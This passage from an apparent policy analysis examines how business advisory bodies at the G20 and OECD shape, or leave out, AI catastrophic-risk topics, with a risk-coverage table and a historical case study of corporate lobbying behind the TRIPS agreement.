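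Governments may also want light rules for their own reasons. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that since 2022 policymakers around the world have come to believe that removing safety oversight will bring security by stopping a rival, whether China or the United States, from dominating AI. Abiri thinks they are wrong and that a race without guardrails endangers everyone. A minister who holds this belief would leave safety out of a communiqué even without the B20's influence.

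But companies make the same argument. In the news articles that Birhane and colleagues coded, national interest, including talk of an "AI race", was the third most common justification for corporate influence. Their label for governments that adopt industry's framing appeared most often alongside arguments about competitiveness, in eight articles. People interviewed by Wei and colleagues also described companies warning officials about an arms race with China. Governments and companies may have reached the idea separately, and news reports can't show who persuaded whom.

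### The companies that warned of extinction

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two weeks earlier, Altman had suggested at a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. Few industries have described their own products as this dangerous, and critics questioned the executives' motives.

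Some argued that the warnings drew attention away from harms that were already happening. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues had made this complaint that spring, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) partially checked this claim in *Brainrot* by searching the technical documents of seven leading model families, published between 2022 and 2025, for keywords on different kinds of harm. Discrimination and hate speech featured throughout, even as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons received more attention in the last two years.

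Companies and academic researchers both neglected some present harms, above all addiction to AI assistants and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Only ten of roughly 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to cognitive and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute some of this neglect to commercial incentives, since a company gains little by encouraging people to use its assistant less. These incentives explain the neglect better than talk of extinction does. However, a keyword search only shows what companies mention, and attention in a company's technical report is not the same as attention in a ministerial meeting.

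### Licences and larger rivals

A second group of critics, many sceptical of regulation in general, suspected that the companies wanted rules smaller rivals could not afford. They often cite the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. This version of the argument can hold even if nobody is lying about the danger.

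Metcalf (2025), in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which the paper defines as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. The usual meaning is broader and includes a company blocking a rule, since that also turns policy away from the public interest. Metcalf urges caution about how governments write safety rules, and this argument can be right even if the risks of AI are real.

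Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, extends the worry to nearly every law that targets a new technology. A few large companies gain a lot from a badly designed rule, while its cost is spread so thinly over everyone else that hardly anyone organises against the rule. Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm and the enforcement of contracts. If Dickinson is right, a law on biased hiring software could entrench large companies as easily as a law on biological weapons, so the argument gives no more reason to distrust laws on catastrophic risks than other laws on AI.

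How far a safety regime favours incumbents depends heavily on its design. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who choose to join. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A start-up that stayed out would compete without this protection, so the scheme could favour incumbents. But Ball also wants rules to apply to frontier companies instead of to models above a fixed threshold, partly because technical progress would eventually bring smaller firms over any such threshold. That part of the proposal could spare small firms.

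### Safety research as a reason to wait

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that AI companies can use safety evaluations to influence future law. It builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's observation that companies can use technology to reduce the burden of the law, either by avoiding existing rules or by influencing future ones. In the paper's account, a company promises to add certain protections if its tests find a dangerous capability. It presents the tests as rigorous enough to support that promise, but also as part of a science too young for governments to write into law. Further research then makes the voluntary promise look sounder, while governments keep putting off legislation.

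Yew and Judge quote both OpenAI and Anthropic calling this science "nascent". In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, Amodei gave that as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge add that the British government's AI institute often does not publish its test results, so the public has to trust a largely private process. They do not argue that safety techniques fail, and a method that protects people can also help a company resist a law.

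The evidence for this argument consists of company statements and the reasoning that connects them. It shows how the strategy could work, but it is weaker evidence that any government was misled by it. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is also more mixed than the quotation suggests, since the company cautiously supported the bill in August 2024. Still, unlike the licensing theory, the argument explains why companies might talk constantly about extreme risk and prefer no binding rule on it.

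### The replies

Many people who worry about catastrophic risk have nothing to gain from an AI company's success. The signatories of the 2023 statement included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and many other academics. By October 2026, in an interview with the newsletter Transformer, Bengio was urging people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Companies may have amplified the concern in 2023, but it did not originate with them and does not depend on their support.

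The companies' own lobbying also counts against the claim that they wanted strict rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group very critical of the industry, reports that much of the industry fought SB 1047, although the bill would have required only basic documentation and review from the largest developers of a narrow class of models. The governor vetoed it. In a small set of press articles, Birhane and colleagues found 11 recurring arguments that served to justify corporate influence, and none was that AI might cause a catastrophe. Despite the small sample, this is consistent with the record on SB 1047.

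SB 53, the bill that followed, required the biggest developers to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to the California broadcaster KQED. It covered only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*. Such a rule costs incumbents money and exempts start-ups, the reverse of what the bootlegger story predicts.

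### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of the US Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill already before Congress. Under the leaked bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

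Outside evaluators would check the companies' models, but they would need no licence, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

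Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned some of the company's published ideas into legislative language and left out other things it wanted. He said its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counters that a draft that circulates among lawmakers can become the starting point for negotiation even if its authors hope for more.

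The draft fits Yew and Judge's criticism better than the licensing theory, since a company trying to shut out rivals would be unlikely to ask for evaluators but not licences. The draft would have bound large developers, including Anthropic, fairly lightly. But the strongest objections came from safety advocates who wanted tougher rules on the same dangers. Companies can try to weaken the catastrophic safety agenda from inside, and this episode suggests that others will notice and resist.

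### An industry with several interests

Frontier AI companies disagree with one another about safety rules, so claims about what "AI companies" want should name the companies. In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes (Munis 2026, *Fortune*). Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. It also reportedly broke with other technology companies over a Massachusetts bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*).

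Firms that use AI without building frontier models, such as banks, carmakers and retailers, have different interests from developers. They want reliable products and clear rules on who pays when a product fails. They might prefer safety duties to fall on the developer, while a developer might prefer governments to regulate particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models this division mathematically, with one company creating a general-purpose system and another adapting it for a specific field. In the model, weak rules on the second company alone can make the final product less safe, probably because the creator leaves more of the safety work to its customer. Suitable standards for both companies can improve both safety and performance. A committee of firms that use AI would have good reason to raise this point.

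General business federations represent all of these companies and many others that have little to do with AI, so they can view safety rules differently from the firms the rules would bind. The Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, two American trade groups, opposed SB 53 even though Anthropic, one of the few companies it covered, supported it.

The formal advisory bodies mostly represent federations and firms that use AI, as the membership of Business at OECD and the leadership of the B20's digital task force in 2025 show. The division between users and developers is not strict, because Microsoft and Amazon have also helped to lead B20 task forces, and Amazon develops its own models and has invested heavily in Anthropic. Still, a typical member would gain from common rules and cheaper adoption, and few would have to test a model for biological weapons capability. If these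 bodies say little about catastrophic risk, their members may be indifferent to it. Indifference would narrow the agenda as much as hostility, but it would be easier to correct because nobody would be defending the omission.

### Predictions that could separate the views

If the state-centred view is right, official texts should change when the host or a major government changes, while business recommendations stay much the same. Britain, which made extreme risk the theme of its 2023 AI summit, takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. If extreme risk returns that year without any push from the B20, that would favour the state-centred view. If business influence is strong, the subject should stay out of official texts even under a host that wants it, or disappear from drafts after business has commented.

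If safety is partly an industry agenda, texts that mention extreme risk should rely on company testing and voluntary commitments, and should give less space to present harms such as discrimination or job losses. These texts should also appear most often where frontier AI companies have direct access to ministers. If mentions of extreme risk and present harms appear and disappear together, the claim that one displaces the other looks weak.

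The demotion of the B20 in 2026 is a small test of whether industry advisory bodies influence the agenda. The ministers' AI text came before the B20 summit, so the B20's formal recommendations were not needed to produce the text's emphasis on growth. However, business had other ways to reach the White House, and the administration already wanted a growth agenda. When a government and business want the same thing, it is impossible to tell from the text which of them secured it, so the most useful evidence comes from years when they disagreed.

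## Which AI risks business bodies raise and which they leave out

In their recent papers, business advisory bodies ask governments to deal with AI risks including public distrust, skills shortages, attacks on companies' AI systems and incompatible national rules. But Business at OECD's February 2026 paper contains nothing on the use of AI to cause mass casualties or on the loss of human control over advanced systems, and the summary of advice that the B20 gave G20 leaders in 2025 mentions neither danger. The think tanks and civil society groups that advise the G20 put more emphasis on harms that AI companies cause, but they didn't name those two dangers either when they set out their concerns.

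The International AI Safety Report provides an outside list of risks to check the papers against. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated its advisory panel. The second edition, published in February 2026, covers eight risks. Four involve deliberate misuse: scams and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons. Two are failures of the systems themselves, which may be unreliable or escape human control. The last two are harm to jobs and harm to human autonomy, for example when people lose the habit of thinking problems through themselves. The first edition, from January 2025, also had headings for bias, environmental damage and the gap between countries in AI research.

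### Business at OECD's nine priorities

In its paper, Business at OECD names nine priority areas for the OECD: innovation, trade, the public sector, small firms, finance, work, education, healthcare and agriculture. Most of the recommendations would help AI spread. Business at OECD asks governments to take an "AI-first" approach to public administration and to loosen purchasing rules that slow it down. It also asks for more financial support for small farms that adopt AI. In healthcare, it asks for clearer rules on professional liability, because many clinicians worry about who will be responsible when they rely on AI. The paper usually presents risks as reasons people hesitate to use AI.

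The section on safety, "Safeguard Trust and Safety", follows the same pattern. In the first of its two items, Business at OECD calls for wide adoption of trusted AI tools. In the second, it asks policymakers to support shared tools for measuring, documenting and evaluating AI systems, and for giving redress. It says these shared tools would help find risks early and cut compliance costs for firms that work across borders. In principle, the same tools could test whether a model helps someone build a weapon, so people who want to prevent AI catastrophes could build on this request.

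The paper also recommends tiered regulation, with stricter duties for riskier uses. It lists risks ranging from unreliable operation and discrimination to "broader societal or security implications", but doesn't specify which belong in the top tier. Two governments could both follow this advice and write very different rules, if one put loss of control in the top tier and the other put biased credit scoring there.

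Business at OECD is most specific about threats to companies. It lists data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), model theft, manipulation of the instructions a system receives, and attacks through software suppliers. It asks for security measures throughout a system's life, including testing, monitoring and incident response plans. Some of this overlaps with the catastrophic safety agenda, since a thief who steals a powerful model can also remove its safeguards, but the paper presents model theft as a problem for the owner.

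The paper does not discuss biological weapons. It mentions synthetic biology once, in a list of emerging technologies changing the economy alongside AI, and describes disease outbreaks as something AI can help health services handle. It presents AI agents, which carry out tasks under varying degrees of human supervision, mainly as a way to save time on jobs such as tax filing and benefits applications. It calls for human oversight in finance, where a bank might use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Such oversight would catch a bad lending decision, but the risk described in the Safety Report is that nobody can correct or shut down a system.

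The paper proposes no limits on development, such as a capability threshold at which a company must pause or seek permission. It instead recommends more investment in computing capacity, data centres and electricity. It does support some restraint on release, in the form of "responsible" publication of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Business at OECD's request to reduce barriers such as "mandated disclosure of model weights or source code" bears most directly on catastrophic safety. Companies have sought similar protection for source code in trade agreements. Business at OECD adds that governments should safeguard trust and security, but it does not distinguish between publishing a model's weights and showing them to an inspector in confidence. Publishing them would help people who want to misuse the model, while confidential access might help an inspector find out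 what the model can do. A trade rule written in the paper's terms could prevent governments from requiring either.

Much of the paper's evidence comes from consultancies, including PwC, KPMG, Deloitte and Boston Consulting Group, and from the OECD itself. This resembles the citation pattern that Tran and colleagues found among American trade associations. The published file also contains what looks like an earlier draft's name, "Disney comment-(Clean) REV7", so Disney probably commented on the text, though the file name doesn't show what it asked for. The finished paper calls for both effective protection of intellectual property and support for open-source AI, a combination that members with different interests could accept.

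### The B20's papers of 2024 and 2025

B20 Brasil's *Posicionamento do B20 para AI* combines the AI recommendations of the 2024 cycle's task forces into a single position. It begins by arguing that cybersecurity and universal internet access, achieved through modern regulation and public-private partnerships, should come before any discussion of AI. These priorities are reasonable for countries where many people are offline, although they leave less room for risks from AI itself.

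*Digital Transformation* (B20 South Africa, 2025) devotes one of its four recommendations to AI. The recommendation calls for "secure, trustworthy, inclusive and human-centric AI", and its single action is to align countries around a common governance framework. Two of its three supporting case studies are earlier G20 agreements on AI, from India's presidency in 2023 and Brazil's in 2024, so the B20 was recommending something close to what governments had already written.

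The paper's introduction discusses jobs more openly. It cites an estimate that AI-driven automation will create 11 million jobs worldwide and displace nine million, and calls for governments and businesses to retrain workers and support those who lose out, including through social protection.

The forewords to B20 South Africa's task force paper help show whether business papers leave out risks that their own members take seriously. The task force's web page lists no co-chair from Google, but the finished paper includes a co-chair's foreword by Charles Murito, who directs Google's government affairs in sub-Saharan Africa. Google, a frontier AI company, therefore helped lead the group alongside Microsoft, which also develops its own models. Both companies publish policies on severe risks from their most capable models, including help with biological weapons. Murito wrote about connecting young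 people to the internet. Kate Purchase of Microsoft wrote about putting AI to work at scale and asked for more agreement on how to build trust in AI and spread its use. The nearest thing to a warning came from Ling Hai of Mastercard, who called cybersecurity central to trust and urged vigilance about "unintended consequences".

The companies with the most knowledge of extreme risks were among the group's leaders, and they used their foreword to discuss access and adoption. A foreword is a short promotional text, though, so it would be unfair to expect a threat assessment in one.

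AI governance became even less prominent in the final communiqué to leaders. B20 South Africa (2025) condensed the work of eight task forces into five strategic themes, one of them on digital technology and skills. The four example actions under that theme are better connectivity, skills training, digital public infrastructure such as electronic identity systems, and support for technology hubs and start-ups. The recommendation on AI governance appears only later, in a one-page summary of the digital paper.

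That summary begins by reporting that the share of people willing to trust AI fell from 63% in 2022 to 46% in 2025, and attributes the fall to bias, opaque use and a lack of ethical safeguards. It adds that AI use is outpacing regulation and that international coordination is "now urgent". This should surprise critics who expect business always to resist regulation. But the summary doesn't say what duties the common framework should contain.

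The B20's integrity task force also dealt with AI, listing fraud that uses it among the new challenges facing anti-corruption work in a paper by B20 South Africa (2025). The employment task force expected AI to make work through digital platforms more viable, and according to the communiqué it asked the G20 to support "maximum flexibility" in new policies on such work. People who label data for AI companies often work through these platforms, and some of the groups outside business became concerned about their conditions.

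### What the other groups raised

In 2024 the G20's civil society, labour, think tank and women's engagement groups (C20, L20, T20 and W20) issued a joint text on AI, the São Luís Declaration. The business group, the B20, did not sign it. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), the declaration recognises both benefits and risks and calls for AI to be ethical, sustainable and inclusive. T20 South Africa's policy brief *Transparency for Trust* (2025) cites the declaration in support of giving the Global South a larger part in AI governance. The brief proposes a system for rating AI on transparency, inclusivity and fairness, with particular attention to bias and cultural diversity in language models.

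Civil society and think tanks worried more than business about what AI does to politics. In a joint statement, T20 and C20 (2024) warned that online disinformation and hateful content harm both individuals and the social fabric of democracies. T20 Brasil's *Task Force 05 Statement* lists decent work and the regulation of digital platforms among the priorities of the think tanks' digital group that year. Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, writing about the group's work, described the danger as technology that reinforces social inequality or creates new ethical dilemmas.

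Inequality became the main theme under South Africa's G20 presidency. T20 South Africa's *Digital Transformation* starts from the claim that the digital economy is becoming more concentrated and is widening gaps within and between countries. In its closing text, *T20 Communiqué 2025* (2025), the group asks the G20 to address digital inequality and build the infrastructure for equitable data governance. Business groups also want to connect people who are offline. But the think tanks name concentration as a cause of these gaps, while Business at OECD mentions competition only briefly, as one of the things AI in finance should support.

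Research ICT Africa's *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) gives the fullest list of harms. The think tank says it helped South Africa widen a G20 discussion that had concentrated on privacy and security. The wider agenda included the exploitation of workers who mine minerals, label data and moderate content; the energy and water that data centres use; and damage to democracy from deepfakes and misinformation. Research ICT Africa had good access to the G20 as a knowledge partner to its digital working group, and its researcher Alison Gillwald co-chaired the T20's digital task force, according to *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda* (2025).

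Its account of its own influence needs the same caution as the B20's would. South Africa's government probably wanted a wider agenda already. Still, the episode shows that an organisation outside business can fill the kind of advisory role that consulting firms usually have in the B20, and get some of its subjects discussed.

### The texts compared

The table below compares these texts on the eight risks in the 2026 Safety Report and on four others that the groups raised. A risk counts as central if it is the main subject of a heading, priority or recommendation. It counts as mentioned if the text names it anywhere else, as a danger or as something to protect against. Otherwise it counts as absent. Words such as "safe", "trustworthy" and "responsible" don't count on their own, and neither do passages about using AI to fight a problem, such as software that detects fraud.

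The Business at OECD column covers the group's whole 2026 paper. The B20 column covers the communiqué's strategic themes and digital summary, the digital paper's forewords, introduction and recommendations, and the integrity paper's published summary. It leaves out the digital paper's eleven-page chapter on AI governance, so "absent" in this column means that the risk does not appear in the pages busy officials were most likely to read. The other groups' statements are much shorter, and the last column records only whether at least one of those statements named the risk.

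| Risk | Business at OECD, 2026 | B20 South Africa, 2025 | Think tanks and civil society, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and other crime using AI | Absent | Mentioned | Not named |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Mentioned | Absent | Named |
| Cyberattacks, including attacks on AI systems | Central | Mentioned | Not named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Absent | Absent | Not named |
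| Unreliable systems | Central | Absent | Not named |
| Loss of human control | Absent | Absent | Not named |
| Harm to jobs | Central | Central | Named |
| Harm to human autonomy | Absent | Absent | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Mentioned | Mentioned | Named |
| Unequal access to AI and its benefits | Central | Central | Named |
| Environmental cost of AI | Mentioned | Absent | Named |
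| Exploitation of workers who supply AI | Absent | Absent | Named |

Some codes are generous to business. Business at OECD is credited with raising manipulation because it mentions "information integrity" once, while describing the OECD's own Recommendation. Harm to jobs is coded as central for both business bodies because they recommend training, although they present the issue mainly as a shortage of skills. A stricter coder might mark all three entries down, and someone who read "trustworthy" as a reference to reliability would mark the B20 up. Neither change would affect the rows on weapons and loss of control.

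Those two rows are empty for every group, as is the row on human autonomy. The business bodies covered more of the 2026 Safety Report's eight risks than the other groups did, but they also had far more pages. The clearest difference is in the risks outside the Safety Report's list. Only the non-business groups raise the exploitation of workers who label data, and the business bodies mention AI's environmental harm at most in passing. These texts therefore give some support to the claim that business bodies play down harms for which AI companies might have to pay, but not to the claim that only business bodies leave out catastrophic risk.

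The evidence on non-business groups is thinner, because a short statement of purpose can omit a subject that a group covers elsewhere. The T20, for example, publishes many policy briefs by individual researchers, which do not need consensus among its members, and some of them may well deal with extreme risks. The statements still show which dangers the groups chose to put first.

### Why extreme risks are missing

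The simplest explanation is the state-centred one, that advisory bodies write about whatever their forum is already discussing. In a message printed in the B20's communiqué, South Africa's government wrote that the B20's priorities "mirror" those of its own presidency. Farmer's Weekly's *G20 Task Force Three* reported that the presidency's AI task force worried about poorer countries becoming "sites of data extraction" in a new layer of global inequality. When the task force met in September 2025, G20 members reaffirmed an approach to AI that was "development-oriented, innovation-friendly" and based on risk and human rights (G20, 2025). A B20 paper on biological weapons would have had no obvious reader in that process. The think tanks were answering the same presidency, which would help explain why their lists leave out similar risks.

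A forum's remit explains such omissions less well at the OECD. The OECD's Recommendation already covers shutting down harmful systems, and the Hiroshima code of conduct behind its reporting framework asks developers to consider chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and models that copy themselves. Business at OECD's paper cites the framework as a good example of the OECD's work on trust but doesn't mention any of those risks.

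Members' own business probably explains more of that omission. The nine priority areas are mostly ones where companies sell or use AI. Stolen models, unreliable products and untrained staff get the most space, and these risks cost companies money directly. Harm to outsiders gets less space, often as a cause of distrust. This pattern is consistent with members being indifferent to mass-casualty misuse, although a serious AI-enabled cyberattack or an engineered pandemic would badly hurt banks, insurers and retailers. Their federations have an interest in prevention, even if they don't seem to have recognised it in these papers.

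Companies may also believe that extreme risks belong in other forums. Google and Microsoft set up the Frontier Model Forum with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 to work on the safety of the most capable models, and in 2024 they signed the safety commitments that governments sought from developers at the Seoul summit. They evidently will discuss the subject among themselves or when governments ask. But neither Business at OECD's paper nor the B20's summary says that it is leaving extreme risks to other forums. Leaving them to others also works only if another forum keeps the subject on its agenda.

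## How companies put intellectual property on the trade agenda

In the 1980s a small group of American companies moved negotiations over patents and copyright from a United Nations agency, where the United States was losing the argument, to the world trade talks, where it had more to bargain with. Those talks produced the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which ministers signed in April 1994 and the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. TRIPS is probably the best-documented case of companies choosing the forum for an international rule, and trade negotiators have since put similar questions about software, and by extension AI, on the trade agenda.

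### Lost sales become a trade complaint

Before TRIPS, governments could decide which kinds of inventions to grant patents for. The main patent treaty, the Paris Convention of 1883, required them to treat foreign inventors like their own citizens, but not to allow patents on any particular kind of product. India's 1970 law allowed patents on ways of making a drug but not on the drug itself, so an Indian firm that found another way to make it could legally sell a much cheaper version. Rich countries had done much the same. Italy, for example, did not grant drug patents until 1978.

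The American drug company Pfizer was losing market share in developing countries, although those markets never brought in much more than 10 to 12% of its sales (Drahos and Braithwaite, 2004, *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?*). Its chairman, Edmund Pratt, took the complaint to Washington. In 1979 President Carter appointed him to the Advisory Committee on Trade Negotiations, which Congress had created to advise the US Trade Representative, the country's chief trade negotiator. Pratt became the committee's chairman in 1981. Its charter called for members from labour, farming and consumer groups as well as industry, but presidents also appointed many very senior executives. The committee set up a task force on intellectual property under John Opel, the chairman of IBM.

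The task force wanted a binding code in the next round of trade talks. In the meantime, it wanted the US government to negotiate with individual countries and threaten those that refused to agree with the loss of American trade. Congress gave the president the means to make such threats in 1984, when it let him withdraw trade benefits from countries that did not adequately protect American intellectual property.

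The companies also had to change how people thought about patents. Sell (2003), in *Private Power, Public Law*, writes that for much of the twentieth century American judges regarded patents as monopolies, which made them an odd cause for supporters of free trade. Pfizer and its allies presented copying abroad as theft. A 1982 *New York Times* article headlined "Stealing from the Mind", published under a senior Pfizer executive's name, accused Brazil, Canada, India and others of taking American inventions, though it conceded that their laws allowed it. Pfizer also funded think tanks, whose economic reports described the problem as lost markets. This argument was persuasive at a time when the American trade deficit was growing, from $31 billion in 1980 to $170 billion in 1987.

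The official estimate of what weak intellectual property protection abroad cost American firms came largely from the firms themselves. In 1987, the Trade Representative asked the US International Trade Commission to measure these losses. The commission sent firms questionnaires and estimated losses of $43 billion to $61 billion, though it admitted that the true figure could be anywhere between $24 billion and $102 billion, depending on the firms that had not replied. Emmert's 1990 law article, *Intellectual Property in the Uruguay Round*, criticised the commission for ignoring the possibility that firms had inflated their losses because they knew politicians would use the results. Emmert still thought the study had helped to win over opponents of a trade deal on patents.

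### Why the forum mattered

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers the Paris Convention, was the obvious place to negotiate patent rules. But by the mid-1980s developing countries made up two thirds of the convention's members, and they wanted looser rules, especially more freedom to issue compulsory licences, which let someone make a patented product without the owner's consent. The United States had hoped to raise standards at a conference to revise the convention, which began in 1980, but ended up defending the existing ones. One commentator described it as "alone and almost isolated".

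The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, offered two things that WIPO lacked. Governments bargained over many subjects at once in GATT talks, so the United States and Europe could offer to buy more farm goods and textiles in return for patent protection. The trade system also had a procedure for settling disputes. Under the rules governments eventually agreed on, a country that breaks its promises on patents can face tariffs on its goods.

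To get into this forum, the companies had to persuade governments that patents were a trade matter. Once governments accepted that, officials whose expertise was in tariffs took over a subject that patent offices and health ministries had handled. Many delegations had no intellectual property expert, and Drahos and Braithwaite think this is one reason so many countries signed an agreement that was against their interests.

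When ministers met at Punta del Este, Uruguay, in September 1986 to launch the new round of trade talks, India, Brazil and other developing countries argued that patent standards belonged in WIPO. They lost, but the text they accepted looked harmless. It allowed negotiators to clarify existing trade rules and "elaborate as appropriate new rules and disciplines". All of TRIPS was negotiated under that wording. A government that opposes a subject may therefore do better to try to keep it out of the talks than to rely on cautious wording.

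### The committee and its 1988 proposal

In March 1986, six months before the Uruguay meeting, Pratt and Opel founded the Intellectual Property Committee, a group of chief executives from large American companies. Sources disagree about its size, perhaps because the membership changed over the years. Drahos and Braithwaite count thirteen companies. Sell counts twelve, but her footnote on the 1986 membership names only eleven, including Pfizer, IBM, Merck, Monsanto and General Motors. Pratt recalled "more than a dozen" in *Intellectual Property Rights and International Trade*, a speech published by Pfizer.

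The American government encouraged the group. Clayton Yeutter, the Trade Representative, worried that other rich countries cared too little about intellectual property. Drahos and Braithwaite quote an account in which the Trade Representative tells business that he is convinced, but that his foreign counterparts "are under no pressure from their industry", and asks whether business can create that pressure. The American government was therefore using companies to lobby other governments, which neither a purely state-centred account nor a simple account of companies lobbying governments would predict.

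The committee sent delegations to Europe in June 1986 and to Japan in August. Its partners were UNICE, the European employers' confederation, and Keidanren, the Japanese business federation. *Analysis of the Political Processes for the Formation of the TRIPs Agreement* (Nishimura 2007) draws on interviews and on Japanese and European material that earlier studies neglected. Neither federation was keen at first. European industry mostly wanted action against counterfeit goods. Steel and other traditional industries, which had little interest in patents, dominated Keidanren. The Japanese joined partly to restrain the Americans, whose plans for protecting software alarmed Japanese computer firms.

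The three groups then negotiated with one another for nearly two years. They agreed early on that drugs themselves should be patentable. They argued longer over software, for which the Japanese wanted a special law, and over trade secrets, where the Americans gave way and accepted the term "proprietary information". On 14 June 1988 they published a proposal of almost a hundred pages and gave it to the GATT secretariat.

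Official positions moved in the same direction soon afterwards. In 1987, the European Community had offered detailed ideas on enforcement but nothing concrete on what governments should protect. By early July 1988, negotiators had a new European paper on substantive standards, according to the minutes in GATT's *Meeting of Negotiating Group of 5-8 July 1988* (1988). The published proposal came only three weeks earlier, too late to explain the paper, but UNICE had been pressing the European Commission to widen its position since at least May 1987. The Commission also had its own reason to do so, because it wanted protection for the names of European wines and was prepared to support American and Japanese demands in exchange. According to Nishimura, the US government softened its proposals too, partly because the committee told it that Europe and Japan would never accept them.

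Developing countries faced more direct pressure. In October 1988 the United States raised tariffs on $39 million worth of Brazilian goods because Brazil did not patent drugs. In 1989 it put five of the ten governments most opposed to TRIPS on its watch lists. Brazil promised a new patent law in June 1990, which left India almost alone in its opposition. Meanwhile, delegations from the Intellectual Property Committee visited Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore to argue that these economies had different interests from India and Brazil.

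### What business obtained and what it did not

The 1988 proposal called for patents on products and processes "without discrimination as to subject matter". A WIPO study that year found that 49 of the 98 members of the Paris Convention did not grant patents on drugs. According to *Protection of Intellectual Property*, a summary by Japan's trade ministry, TRIPS bars governments from excluding drugs and requires patents to last at least 20 years from the date of application. Business won almost everything it sought on patent coverage, although governments may still refuse to patent plants and animals. It also won copyright protection for computer programs, which only 20 countries offered in 1988.

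Business was much less successful in limiting exceptions to patents. It had proposed severe limits, but TRIPS allows compulsory licences. Governments must meet conditions, such as paying the owner, but the agreement does not restrict the grounds on which they may issue a licence. Drahos and Braithwaite conclude that the United States failed to weaken compulsory licensing or to rule out parallel importing, which means buying a genuine product where it is cheap and reselling it elsewhere without the patent owner's permission. Negotiators could not agree on parallel importing and left each country to decide.

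The timing of drug protection also disappointed the companies. In *Update on International Negotiations on Intellectual Property Rights*, Gorlin (1993), who had been a consultant to Pratt's trade advisory committee, described the December 1991 draft that became the basis of the final deal. The draft let developing countries wait up to ten years before patenting drugs and gave no retroactive protection to drugs already in development. Pratt later called the standards "good" but "still inadequate". These gaps make it hard to call the final text a copy of the proposal, but the proposal had settled which questions the negotiators addressed.

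### Who made the agreement

Sell argues that private companies identified a trade problem, devised a solution and turned it into a proposal that governments could adopt. In her view, the companies drove the process, which accounts that mention only states leave out, and they got most of what they wanted. She attributes the twelve executives' success partly to American worries about competitiveness, which had made Washington receptive, and remarks that the companies would have achieved little if they had been based in Burma.

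Sell's best evidence is that Pfizer also led a campaign for rules on foreign investment in the same round of talks, with the same resources and access to the same government, but the resulting agreement disappointed the company. Wealth and access therefore can't explain TRIPS on their own. Sell suggests that organisation made part of the difference, because the Intellectual Property Committee was a small group formed for one purpose and bypassed the usual trade associations. However, two or three cases are too few to separate the effect of organisation from that of the subject, and governments may have been more reluctant to give up control over investment than over intellectual property.

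The people who negotiated TRIPS give a different account in *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015), a collection of their recollections published by the WTO. The editors give much of the credit to the chairman, the Swedish diplomat Lars Anell, to the GATT secretariat, and above all to the delegates. Many of the hardest arguments were between rich countries. Jayashree Watal, who negotiated for India before she joined the WTO, describes how delegates put compulsory licences and governments' own use of patents under one heading, which left governments free to choose their grounds for both. India's chief negotiator, A.V. Ganesan, admits that India failed to get its demands met at the end, but thinks TRIPS may have been "a blessing in disguise".

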